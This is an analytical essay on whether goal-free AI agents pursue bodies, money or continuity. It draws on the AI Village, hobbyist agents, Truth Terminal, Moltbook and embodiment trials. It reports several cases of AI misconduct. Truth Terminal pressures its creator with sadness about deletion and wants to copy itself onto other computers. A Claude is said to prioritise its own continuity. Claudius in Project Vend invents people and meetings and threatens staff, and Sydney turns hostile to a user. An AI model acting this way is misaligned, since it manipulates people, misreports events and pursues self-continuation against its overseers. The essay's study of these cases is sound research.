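| 25–29 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4: the number puzzle 2048. Claude Opus 4.1: Sudoku. Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a newsletter about AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro: reports on supposed faults in the platform. o3: a search for a missing spreadsheet |
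| 6–10 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: computer-generated art. Claude 3.7 Sonnet: data visualisation. Claude Opus 4.1: a comparison of online learning sites. GPT-5: an archive of AI papers. o3: a bot that fetches NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Gemini 2.5 Pro: a news tool |
| 8–12 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: philosophical letters to people. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1: emptying their inboxes. DeepSeek-V3.2: a dashboard of Village activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro: catalogues of supposed faults |
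| 16–20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: a toolkit for community clean-ups. Claude Haiku 4.5: a guide to community action. GPT-5.1: safety rules for civic projects. GPT-5: a checker for calendar files. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2: dashboards of the Village's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a second Claude Opus 4.5: a "time capsule" of Village history. Claude Opus 4.5: articles, one with a human researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6: essays on groups of agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro: an email script |

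This gives 30 choices. The sorting below is rough, because a dashboard about the Village could just as well count as software.

| Type of goal | Aug | Oct | Dec | Feb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, dashboards or fault reports about the Village | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Writing, art and correspondence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Other software and data projects | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Community guides and safety rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
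| Research and archiving | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Games and puzzles | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Emptying an inbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A body or a physical device | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money or computing power for itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How free the choices were

The staff's messages explain some of these numbers. The opening message in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), from October, let the agents choose any goal but asked them to "pick something that doesn't involve creating documents or spreadsheets". It also asked them to stop reporting bugs, most of which were their own mistakes with the mouse and keyboard. The agents had recently been doing a lot of both. The message then reminded them that there was "a whole Internet out there" and that they had computers to use, which gave them little reason to seek a body.

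In AI Digest's *Each agent* (December 2025), the message asked the agents for something entirely new and suggested emptying their inboxes as a side-quest. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the side-quest their main project, so the message had suggested at least two of the 30 choices. The message no longer included October's request about bugs, and both Gemini agents immediately resumed cataloguing them. They gave names such as "The Toast Blockade" to obstacles on the screen, until one of the Village's creators told them again that they were probably clicking in the wrong place.

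The February message, in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions. The week was unusually productive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which arrived on the third day, wrote 24 essays that day and 28 the next. The message directly asked agents to continue when they would otherwise have finished their work and stopped, so this output isn't evidence that the models themselves are restless.

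Past work influenced the agents at least as much as the messages did. In the week before the August one, their assigned goal was to complete as many games as possible, and two agents carried on with games into the August week. During the assigned week, o3 had been searching its browser history for a spreadsheet, and it kept searching in its free time. The staff eventually told it that the spreadsheet had never existed. The February week followed a project to clean up a park, and two agents wrote guides to organising clean-ups and similar events.

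Agents seem to pick goals from what is already in their context. A Village agent's context is full of material about the Village, which would explain the ten choices about the Village itself, and has little about robots or bodies. The zero in the table is therefore decent evidence about agents in this kind of setting, but much weaker evidence about an agent whose memory file or reading already includes talk of having a body.

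Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries of all four weeks, and they contain errors, as AI Digest warns they may. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, on the August week, reports that Claude Opus 4 made its first 512 tile in the game 2048 on the first day and its first ever 128 tile later. This is impossible, because a player makes a 512 by merging smaller tiles, including 128s. A second summary for February, AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), credits GPT-5.2 with a graph of which agents had worked together, while the first credits Claude Opus 4.6. The summaries also leave out some agents, such as Grok 4 in August and October.

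Mistakes of this kind misstate who did what. They would be unlikely to hide an agent that spent a week pricing robot arms, since a summary would normally include that. But if an agent wrote once in the chat that it would like a body and then went back to its dashboard, neither the summaries nor the count would show it. AI Digest has now released the full transcripts to researchers, who could search them for such remarks.

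The Village once gave its agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for it. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes the episode in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this back to a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the group had expanded it into a "Global Data Mosaic" with buried time capsules and environmental sensor readings from around the world.

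This is the closest the Village agents came to acting on physical things in their free time, and the subject came from the tool. They used it to plan a project for people to carry out. Nobody proposed that a person should build a robot for an agent or lend it one. As Kozobarich says, though, the Village is closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. Each agent can read what the others choose, so 30 choices are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones. Three agents worked on the time capsule in February partly because the project already existed and they could join it.

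Later evidence fits the same pattern. In January 2026 the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as their leader and let it set the goal for everyone. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, the group built an interactive fiction game and then began a knowledge base. The count above excludes further free periods that ended on 2 April and, for the less capable agents, on 27 April.

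From July to November 2026, the agents' system prompts instead gave them individual goals. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) mentions one exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, which joined without a goal. It started reviewing the other agents' work and later took on a forecast of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific.

### Agents that people set loose in public

Hobbyists have also given money to single agents. A software developer in Germany set up ALMA, a Claude agent, on OpenClaw and gave it email, a Twitter account, shell access and $100 in cryptocurrency. The developer reports giving it no instructions. It runs 24 sessions a day, four on the larger Opus model for strategy and 20 on the cheaper Sonnet for daily work.

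The developer reports that in its first five days, ALMA wrote essays, contacted other agents on Twitter and answered a critic who had argued that AI was destroying open-source software. It then compared platforms for donating cryptocurrency and sent about $40 to a children's hospital in Uganda. It had nearly donated at midnight just to prove that it could do something, but waited until morning and did some research first.

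ALMA gave away $40, two fifths of its money, rather than saving it for something like a robot arm. This is a fairly clear counterexample to the idea that a free agent will start gathering resources. Although ALMA had no instructions, other things in its context could still influence what it did. Unless the developer removed it, OpenClaw's default persona file described the model as becoming someone, and having a wallet and a Twitter account suggests things to do. People can also write to ALMA on Twitter. The developer says that OpenClaw marks these messages as untrusted, which may stop the agent from obeying them, but the model still reads them and can pick up ideas.

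Other agents did try to earn money. Aurora (2026), an agent that blogs about itself, had full control of a Linux machine, a payment card with £200 on it and the instruction "Do as you please." On its first day it checked its email, tried to open a freelancing account, wrote a blog post and chose its name. It later tried to earn a living and, after 128 sessions, reported in *I'm an Autonomous AI Trying to Earn a Living on the Internet* that it had earned no money.

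sami openlife (2026), in *$600 to Live*, describes a harsher arrangement. The agent's instructions were to "live freely" on a budget of $600, enough for thirty days, with a shutdown when the money ran out. Its post sums up the starting position as a file system and the internet, followed by "No body. No bank account." The agent had therefore noticed that it had no body, and it wrote this down as a fact about its situation without adding that it wanted one.

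The agent had a pressing reason to think about money, because it would stop running when its budget was gone. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, it lists essays, a small website where agents can leave writing, a paper on memory for a conference on artificial life, and a request for support. Its operator created the need for income, so there is little need to assume that the agent looked for it out of a drive of its own. It would be worth running the same agent with the same $600 and no threat of shutdown.

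Two informal reports differ on whether agents care about continuing to exist. In *Clopus-01*, kuberdenis gave one copy of Claude full control of a machine and had it direct a second copy, which picked and put online about 37 projects. Sarah, a Claude user from Sweden, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Claude "consistently prioritized building continuity over everything else" when she gave it as much independence as she could. Szeider's agents never tried to outlast their sessions, but they already had a database that kept their notes from cycle to cycle, and Sarah had been talking with Claude for about two months about how it functions.

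All of these trials are public because somebody found them interesting. An agent that asks for a body is much more likely to get a blog post than one that spends a month writing prime-number checkers. If agents without a task commonly wanted bodies, that wish should therefore be over-represented in published trials. It is rare in this small group, which is weak evidence that it is uncommon in general, though nobody knows how many trials went unreported. The agents also wrote several of these accounts themselves, for an audience, and a story about survival attracts more readers than a list of software projects.

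On 8 August, openclaw-builder (2026), an OpenClaw agent with an unknown operator, wrote a log entry headed "Becoming alive" about what it had built, learned and failed at that day. Under "Want" it listed "a small budget, a camera, a personal domain live" and a serious practice of personal development, and it planned to study the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. A camera is a sensor, so wanting one is a wish for embodiment in a minimal sense, and it reaches the first stage, *stated*. It is unclear whether the goal was suggested or self-generated, because that depends on the agent's persona file and what it had been reading that week, neither of which is public.

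## How a stated goal carries over from one session to the next

On 8 August, openclaw-builder wrote that it wanted a camera. Whether it still wanted one on 9 August depended on the text its program loaded that day, because writing the sentence did not change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed during use. If nothing in the new context mentions a camera, the agent will want one only if it comes up with the idea again. The goal can also be lost within one long session if the program summarizes the conversation and leaves it out.

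A goal can carry over to the next session through a memory file, the persona file, the agent's own public posts if it rereads them, or replies from people and other agents. A developer can also train a model on text that contains the goal, and then every session starts with it.

### Memory files and the odds of survival

The agents in Bau Lab's guide keep daily logs, which they review from time to time, copying whatever seems important into their long-term memory file. An agent may therefore stop acting on a wish in Monday's log simply because it did not think the wish worth copying. A wish that looks like unfinished work ("compare arm kits") probably has a better chance of being copied than one that looks like a passing mood.

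If a note has probability p of surviving each session, and the sessions are independent, its chance of surviving n sessions is p^n.

| Chance of surviving one session | After 5 sessions | After 20 | After 100 | Sessions until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Small differences in reliability matter a lot for agents that wake often. ALMA, the agent that gave $40 to a children's hospital, runs 24 sessions a day. If each session had a 99% chance of keeping a note, the note would have a 79% chance of lasting a day and an 18% chance of lasting a week.

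Keeping extra copies of the goal helps, mostly if the agent repairs them. Suppose the agent keeps the goal in two files, and each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in each session. If the agent never compares the files, the chance that at least one still holds the goal after 20 sessions is 23%. If it always restores a lost copy from the other file, the goal disappears only when both copies are lost in the same session, which has a 1% chance. The goal then has an 82% chance of lasting 20 sessions.

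Some of an agent's notes last longer than others. If half have a 90% chance of surviving each session and half have a 99% chance, about 87% of the notes left after 20 sessions will be the longer-lasting kind. An operator who finds an old goal in a memory file therefore shouldn't expect it to disappear on its own.

An agent can also lose a goal and invent it again. Suppose it drops the goal in 10% of the sessions that start with it and writes it again in 2% of those that start without it. In the long run, the goal will be present in 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one sixth, of sessions. Someone who saw it in the first and fiftieth sessions could easily think the agent had kept it throughout. Clearing the memory files and changing nothing else would distinguish the two explanations, because a goal that returns at its usual rate does not depend on the files.

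An agent's pursuit of the same goal across sessions is poor evidence that it strongly wants to achieve it. In the AI Village, o3 spent a free week looking for a spreadsheet that had never existed, apparently because its memory still listed the search as unfinished.

### A persona file and a permanent loop

The persona file is loaded at every session, so a line in it stays until somebody edits the file and does not have to compete with daily notes for space. OpenClaw's default version, SOUL.md, includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. If an agent moves "I want a body" from its notes into SOUL.md, the wish becomes far more likely to last. The model will also read it as part of the description of who the agent is, rather than as something the agent once wrote in its notes.

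In 2026, an operator interested in AI consciousness set up Claude Opus 4.6 to run permanently, using home-made scripts instead of OpenClaw. The scripts woke the agent every five minutes. It ran on a virtual machine and had a separate server to use as it liked. The operator reports that it built and posted everything without supervision. Its SOUL.md file listed various traits, and the main line was "you are not an assistant". The operator also set three objectives: to build, to play and to sustain itself, possibly by paying for its own computing.

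This is a clear case of suggested goals. If the agent writes that it longs to make things or pay its own way, the operator's text is enough to explain why. The third objective is close to an assigned goal, since it nearly tells the agent to earn money for computing. The first two let the agent choose what to build and play, so a specific project could still be its own idea.

The persona file matters more when the interval between wake-ups is short. An agent that wakes every five minutes does so 288 times a day. If each wake-up counted as a session, an ordinary note with a 0.99 probability of surviving each session would have about a 6% chance of lasting until the next day, while the persona file's "you are not an assistant" would be there all 288 times. Lu and colleagues found that models respond mostly to the latest message, so an instruction that returns every five minutes is likely to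 influence the agent more steadily than anything it wrote to itself the day before.

### Truth Terminal: the training

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on X, kept the same stated goals for months in 2024 and received a lot of money as a result. Its goals came from its training data.

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer in New Zealand, began having two copies of Claude 3 Opus talk to each other endlessly on a site called the Infinite Backrooms. He told Pirate Wires that in about a third of some 9,000 conversations, the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, they invented a mock religion around "goatse", a shock image from the early web. Ayrey then wrote a paper with Claude Opus about this religion.

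Ayrey next trained a new bot from Llama 70B, an open model. Accounts of the training text differ. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes it as Ayrey's own conversations with Claude Opus. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on LessWrong, lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and the paper. The reconstruction also claims that Ayrey had retrained Claude, but a reader corrected this in a comment, explaining that he had only given it long, odd prompts. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey wanted a copy of himself, but an error in his code filled the training data with messages that had made Claude refuse, including requests for goatse memes, and the bot turned out much cruder than he had planned.

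According to the last two accounts, the religion was in the training text, so the bot did not need a memory file to keep it. This goal fits the usual labels slightly awkwardly, because a suggested goal is one that a prompt, persona file or conversation pointed towards. But it is much closer to suggested than to self-generated, since Ayrey chose the training text, even if he included some of it by accident.

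The bot's first post on X went up on 17 June 2024. For almost three weeks, according to the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction, it posted jokes and general thoughts without mentioning goatse. On 5 July it announced that it would now get its information mainly from a board on 4chan, a forum known for crude humour. On 8 July, three hours after a user wrote to it about "deep shitposts", it brought up goatse and then stayed on the subject. (Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* dates the first mention to 7 July, which may just be a difference in time zones.)

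The reconstruction's term for this, "sleeper agent", seems too strong. It refers to a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. A model trained partly on goatse jokes was always fairly likely to make one eventually, and a user's crude remark made it more likely. Ayrey had also given the bot access to its earlier posts and conversations, so the first mention made a second more likely, as leading messages do in the character formula.

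### Its goals, and the money

On 8 July, Ayrey published the bot's plan for spending $5 million. The investor Marc Andreessen shared it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal" and started negotiating. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* records one of the bot's replies as "i'd also buy marc andreessen". The bot's plans included a film about the "goatse singularity" and a cryptocurrency, and it asked for money for a new CPU, "AI tunings" and "financial security". It accepted on condition that it could keep to its core goals, which it listed as fart jokes, poetry and the goatse singularity, and it wrote, accurately, that it "was set up" to pursue them.

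The CPU was the closest the agent came to asking for something physical. Pirate Wires also reports that it wanted to get itself onto other computers and later hoped to buy its own data centre. All of these are hardware to run on, and none of its reported goals involves sensors or limbs.

Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that the money went to a wallet whose address the bot had posted, and the reconstruction identifies the wallet as Ayrey's. The gift also brought the bot more followers. It had only a few dozen until Andreessen followed it, according to Helm, a journalist at The Information.

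The larger sums came in October. On the evening of the 10th, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, a user showed it a new cryptocurrency of that name, GOAT. Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy some, and twelve minutes later it said yes. People sent the bot tokens, and the price climbed. Lazar puts the bot's holding at about 1.93 million tokens, whose value passed $1 million when the price reached $0.52. GOAT's total value later reached $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires, and Fartcoin, another coin based on the bot's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. These values are market prices multiplied by the number of tokens, and a holder selling a large share at once would get less.

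Andreessen's firm attributes GOAT to an anonymous developer, and Ayrey denied that he or the bot created it, although some early coverage credited the bot. The bot had listed a cryptocurrency among its plans before Andreessen made his offer, but in its notes for the podcast episode *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the firm claims that the $50,000 sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token.

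### What the model did and what people did for it

The same podcast notes describe Truth Terminal as autonomous and say it generates its posts independently. According to Know Your Meme, Ayrey himself wrote in mid-July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". By October, according to Lazar, the bot could post freely, except that Ayrey removed racist material and chose which posts it replied to. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey also told Agnew that he chose among branches (alternative continuations of the same text) of the bot's output.

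| Act | Who performed it |
|---|---|
| Inventing the religion | Two copies of Claude 3 Opus, in a conversation that Ayrey set up |
| Choosing the training text | Ayrey, partly by mistake |
| Writing the posts and the spending plan | The model |
| Selecting output and deciding which posts to answer | Ayrey |
| Asking for money and agreeing terms | The model, through posts under Ayrey's supervision |
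| Giving $50,000 | Andreessen |
| Holding and moving the money | Ayrey |
| Creating GOAT | An unknown person |
| Endorsing GOAT | The model, after a user showed it the coin and Ayrey asked about it |
| Raising the price | Traders |
| Setting up a foundation to sign contracts for the bot | Ayrey, in January 2025 |

The model wrote text and people did everything else. This still counts as *took effect* on the five-stage scale, because Andreessen and the traders changed what they did after reading the posts, but it is a different sort of effect from an agent buying something itself. Lazar notes that attempts to trick the bot into transferring its funds were pointless, because it could act only through Ayrey.

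Ayrey told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf by being funny and memorable. Soon after he first switched it on, he asked how it felt, and it wrote that it was sad to think he would delete it when he finished playing with it. He later said in a podcast interview that he had decided to play a gullible researcher whom the model manipulates. It's hard to tell how much of this was persuasion and how much was a performance he enjoyed. He also had a financial interest by October, when, according to Lazar, he reported holding 1.25 million GOAT tokens worth over $800,000.

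A person who chooses which of a bot's drafts to post can keep a goal going without meaning to. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of mentioning the religion. If the person reads four drafts for each post and picks one that mentions it whenever there is one, perhaps because it is the funniest, 34% of the posts will mention it. The bot then reads those posts back. Ayrey told Agnew that he looked for novelty, which could just as well have led him to reject a joke the bot had often repeated, so it isn't clear whether his choices strengthened or weakened the goal.

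Mitew (2025), in *Eldritch Technics*, argues that the bot's apparent autonomy results from the relations between its creator, its data, other models and its users. The division of labour in the table fits this well. Mitew also credits the bot with "resistance to containment protocols", but gives no example.

### Audiences as memory

An agent with web search can find accounts of its earlier sessions that other people have published. In early 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat had the internal name Sydney and would argue and make threats in that character. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had helped to expose the name, later asked the chatbot whether it knew who he was. It searched the web, found press reports of their earlier exchange and became hostile. Microsoft had not given it a memory of von Hagen, so its information about him came from conversations that journalists and users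 had found entertaining enough to publish.

People share an agent's strangest remarks online and ignore its routine work, such as spreadsheets, so an agent that looks itself up will find a more dramatic character than it would in its own logs. If an agent once wrote that it wanted a body and the remark attracted attention, it could find that remark online long after the file containing it was gone.

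Replies affect an agent's goals more immediately. Traders sent Truth Terminal tokens and wrote to it constantly in the hope of an endorsement. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its contact with the crypto crowd, whose messages had been giving it new goals.

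An agent's starting context can also come from another agent. Bau Lab's guide describes Flux, an agent that another agent, Ash, set up through conversation, without a human doing the usual set-up. Anything Ash wrote about what an agent is or should want was in Flux's context from the start.

### Moltbook

Moltbook applies this to thousands of agents. Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that a person joins by sending their agent a link to a page of instructions. The agent registers an account, and a new entry on its heartbeat checklist makes it return at intervals of at least four hours. Each visit adds other agents' posts to its context, so the agent will read about consciousness and bodies several times a day even if its operator has never mentioned them.

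Willison found many posts in which agents pondered consciousness and identity, and called them "the expected science fiction slop". Bau Lab's agents also worked together on essays about AI identity there. An agent that reads such posts and then writes one has taken up a suggestion, so agreement among a hundred agents that have read each other's posts is weak evidence that the models share a wish.

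One post that Willison quotes is titled "my human gave me hands (literally)". A man named Shehbaj had connected his Android phone so that his agent could control it remotely, and the agent opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok. A phone has sensors, so this meets a minimal definition of embodiment, but the post does not mention any earlier wish for hands. The owner decided to connect the phone, and the agent described the result in bodily terms, much as a person might.

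The agent may not have written the post, either. The post links to a set-up guide under the owner's name, so he had a reason to want it written. The site instructs agents to post with curl, a standard program for sending web requests, and a person with the account's credentials could type the same command. To join, the owner must post a message on X, which connects the account to a person but doesn't establish who writes under it afterwards. Bau Lab's guide notes a related problem, which is that the site can't stop spam with tests that keep bots out, because it is meant for bots.

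Li's timing study is still the best measurement of how much people were involved. Another reason for caution is that few agents had posted. When Willison wrote on 30 January 2026, the site's counter showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, so at most one agent in ten had written a post. Outsiders saw only a small selection of those posts.

An operator could measure the feed's influence by running two copies of an agent for a month with the same files, but with the Moltbook entry on only one copy's checklist. If only that copy starts asking for a body, the feed is the likely cause.

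### Goals that change while they last

An agent's goal can change from one session to the next because the agent may alter the meaning of its notes each time it summarises them. "Find out what robot arms cost" might become "get a robot arm" without the agent deciding to change the goal. If each session leaves a note with a 99% chance of surviving, the note has an 82% chance of still existing after 20 sessions. If a surviving note also has only a 97% chance of keeping its meaning each time, the chance that it still exists with its original meaning falls to 44%.

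It is reasonable to worry about drift, since Falck and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both measured it, although neither group tested agents pursuing a goal over many sessions. A model that drifts into another character may take on that character's wishes. But practical requests kept the models in the study by Lu and colleagues close to the assistant character, so ordinary work can probably also displace a wish that exists only in the conversation. It would have less effect on a wish that the program reloads from a file every time.

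Truth Terminal kept returning to the same subject, but it also changed over time. Ayrey's program included a warning that the bot sometimes got stuck on one line of thought and an instruction to return to Twitter. According to Know Your Meme, a Claude chatbot in the Backrooms reprimanded it for repeatedly bringing up goatse. But its reasons for wanting money grew from a CPU and financial security to a data centre and planting forests. Pirate Wires reports that by early 2025, after Ayrey had arranged for researchers and others to talk with it regularly, the bot was generous and repeatedly offered him all its coin money. Those conversations may well have caused the change, so it isn't evidence that the bot would have changed that way on its own.

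An operator can track how a stated goal changes between sessions by keeping every past version of the agent's persona and memory files. The first version that contains the goal shows which session to search for its source. Later versions show each rewording and whether the agent or a person made it.

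## Recorded cases of agents and chatbots seeking or receiving a body

Nobody seems to have published a file history like that for an agent that decided by itself to get a body. Public agent logs, forum posts and system cards (developers' reports on how new models behaved in tests) do not appear to contain a first-hand record of such an agent either. The nearest cases are openclaw-builder, which put a camera on its list of wants, and Truth Terminal, which wanted money for a CPU and later for a data centre.

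Most agents' logs are private, so an agent could have looked up prices for robot arms without any outsider finding out. But as with the free-time trials, people would be more likely to write about an agent that asked for a body than about most other agents, so the lack of even one well-documented example suggests that such requests are rare.

In most recorded cases, a person raised the subject of a body first. A researcher, a journalist and a hobbyist each offered one to a model. An agent running a shop claimed to have one already. In a lawsuit against Google, a father alleges that a chatbot sent his son to collect one.

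### A display with 900 moving pins

In *I Gave an AI a Body*, Cyrus Clarke of the MIT Media Lab describes connecting an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to inFORM in early 2026. inFORM, one of his group's machines, is a grid of 30 by 30 motorised pins that rise and fall to make shapes. The agent could write new programs for the display, compile them and run them on the hardware.

Clarke reports that he gave the agent no identity, set behaviours or objectives. By his summary, he instructed it only to discover who it was through this physical form, on its own terms. The agent first made all 900 pins rise and fall slowly, as if the display were breathing. It then raised the outer ring of pins and wrote about having edges for the first time. After that, it produced chaotic spirals and movements towards people standing nearby.

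One reader commented that the sequence could not be random, because the agent had breathed, found its edges and then reached out for connection. It probably wasn't random, but Clarke's longer account of the first day, also called *I gave an AI a Body*, describes conversations that explain much of it.

Clarke had been thinking about letting an AI inhabit the display for almost as long as he had been at MIT. Before connecting anything, he started the agent on his own computer and told it about the machine. In its first message, the agent asked what it should call itself and what kind of presence he wanted it to be, and suggested that it might be "an entity you're bringing into the physical world". Clarke replied that its identity would emerge through its interplay with the display. The agent had therefore been told, before it moved any pins, that it was getting a physical form and that this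 form was supposed to shape its identity.

The agent then filled in the identity file that OpenClaw gives to new agents, entering "becoming" as the kind of creature it was. The word probably came from OpenClaw's default persona file, which includes the line "You're becoming someone." Clarke copied the agent's persona file to the machine that controls the display, but he doesn't reproduce its text.

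The instruction was also more specific than his summary suggests. According to the longer account, Clarke asked the agent to use the display to discover who it was "by talking to me through it". When the pins later began to move in fast spirals, he asked what it was doing, and it answered that it was trying to reach him. He found this surprising, although he had asked it to do so.

The exploration of the edges also followed a conversation. After the breathing, Clarke asked the agent to say hello, and it spelled out "HI, CYRUS!" across the pins. He found this too human. They discussed how it might explore in a less human way, and it then raised the outer pins and wrote, "Where do I end?" The shorter account leaves out the greeting and the discussion, so the agent seems to go straight from breathing to exploring its own boundaries. The agent already had the grid's dimensions, which it gave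 in the same message, so it didn't need to feel for the edge. Clarke doesn't describe the pins sending any signal back to the agent. He added a webcam and speech recognition later.

The breathing is the best remaining candidate for an idea of the agent's own, since neither account indicates that anyone suggested it. However, programmers already use "breathing" for a light that slowly brightens and dims, and a slow rise and fall is among the simplest things that 900 pins can do together. Clarke could test whether his wording prompted it by giving fifty new agents the same display, using his original wording for half of them and simply asking the rest for a demonstration. If the second group started with a slow rise and fall about as often as the first, the breathing would be very weak evidence of wanting to exist in a body.

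Clarke considers such explanations himself. When his office mate Jack came in, Clarke described Jack's personality to the agent, and the pins moved exuberantly. He writes that the agent may have been looking for social acceptance or "simply replaying the adjectives I had provided".

Clarke also did some of the work. The agent wrote a second breathing program after its first one failed, but nothing moved until Clarke had helped relaunch the display's software and then clicked on the new setting.

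The agent contributed more to solving a practical problem. Its responses took 30 to 45 seconds because it wrote new code for each one. When Clarke asked where the time went, it said it spent most of it working out ideas, less on coding and almost none on moving the pins. This seems to be the agent's own estimate, since Clarke doesn't mention anybody timing the steps. When they discussed what to do, the agent proposed a library of reusable gestures. The first six were ripple, pulse, yes, no, think and fear.

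Clarke then built an automated process in which the agent picks an emotion, generates several movements, films each one on the display, scores them for emotional authenticity and distinctiveness, and keeps the one with the highest score. The library now includes a gesture for longing, though so far this means only that the agent judged one movement to fit the word better than the others. Clarke plans a controlled study of how people interpret the gestures, which would test whether they also see longing in this one.

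He has also set up a copy of the agent on a remote server for when the display is off, and the original wrote the copy a letter about their shared identity. He doesn't report that either asked for a better body, or minded being without one. By 20 March 2026 the agent still hadn't named itself.

Clarke proposed the body and told the agent to explore it, so this is an assigned goal that *took effect*. The agent studied the display's code, but Clarke reports no web research. The evidence that the pins moved as described is good, because several colleagues watched and Clarke published videos. The evidence about why the agent moved them is much weaker, because it consists of quotations Clarke selected from one agent's conversations, and he had long wanted to see something like this.

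### A robot arm and a shopping list

A few months later, the journalist Will Knight gave his own OpenClaw agent a robot arm. He reports in WIRED's *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body* (2026) that the agent configured the arm, used it to see and slowly grab things, and trained a second AI model to pick up particular objects and put them down. He concludes that robotics may be close to a breakthrough, because AI models can now make it almost easy to train and control robots, which used to take considerable skill.

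MyClaw's *OpenClaw Gets a Body*, a newsletter for people who run OpenClaw, describes more of the steps in its summary of the article. The arm was a LeRobot model from Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open AI models, and Knight had struggled to set it up himself. The agent calibrated the joints, wrote the control code in Python, identified a red ball and gripped it. The second model was trained later.

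This demonstrates practical ability better than the MIT display does, because gripping a ball either works or fails, while almost any movement of the pins could pass for self-expression. But it is weaker evidence that an agent wanted a body. Knight supplied the arm and the tasks, and nothing in his description of the results suggests that the agent had asked for an arm or cared about having one. The journalist called the arm a "body". If Knight had connected a printer and the agent had installed the driver, it would have done the same sort of work, but probably nobody would have called the printer its body. The Moltbook post about a phone as "hands" has a similar problem.

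The case counts as an assigned goal that took effect. The evidence is an experienced journalist's first-hand account of a single trial, which is enough to establish that the arm worked. It isn't clear which model the agent ran on or whether it looked anything up online, so the trial can't be compared directly with Clarke's.

Alice Plante's account in *Embodiment Is Here* is more informal, but a model in it did express enthusiasm for having a body. Plante, a Claude user, had watched a video of Google's Gemini driving a PiCar, a small robot car. She asked another AI agent about robots, and it listed several options, including the PiCar. She then took the idea to Claude, which she describes as "genuinely delighted at the thought of having a body he could control". Claude encouraged her, promised to help at every step and told her she could build the robot if she could use a screwdriver and follow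 a diagram. She gave it her budget, and they chose the parts together.

Plante suggested the goal to Claude, since she brought up both the subject and a particular robot. Claude might have been just as delighted if she had suggested a greenhouse. The account is one user's memory of a conversation she enjoyed, so it is weak evidence even for the exact words used.

Still, this sequence is probably the easiest way for a model to end up with a robot. The model needs no bank card or shell access. It only has to respond warmly to somebody who already likes the idea and who then buys and assembles the parts. Claude reached *researched* at most, and only if it looked up products rather than recalling them from training. Plante made all the changes in the physical world.

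### The shopkeeper who promised to deliver in person

Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's Project Vend, wrote as if it already had a body. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers by text and asked Andon Labs employees to restock the shop, which they did.

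Claudius's instructions described it as a digital agent that could have people at Andon Labs do physical tasks for it. Shanahan and colleagues had expected that a model told it was an AI would not play a character with a body. Claudius is a fairly direct counterexample, at least for a model of that generation in a long and messy run.

Anthropic's report on the project, *Project Vend* (2025), dates the start of the episode to 31 March. Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it became annoyed and threatened to look for other restocking services. It also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing the blue blazer and red tie.

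Anthropic employees answered that a language model can't wear clothes or carry out a delivery. Claudius became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes record a meeting with security in which it was told that it had been modified to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had played the joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff, returned to its normal work and stopped claiming to be human.

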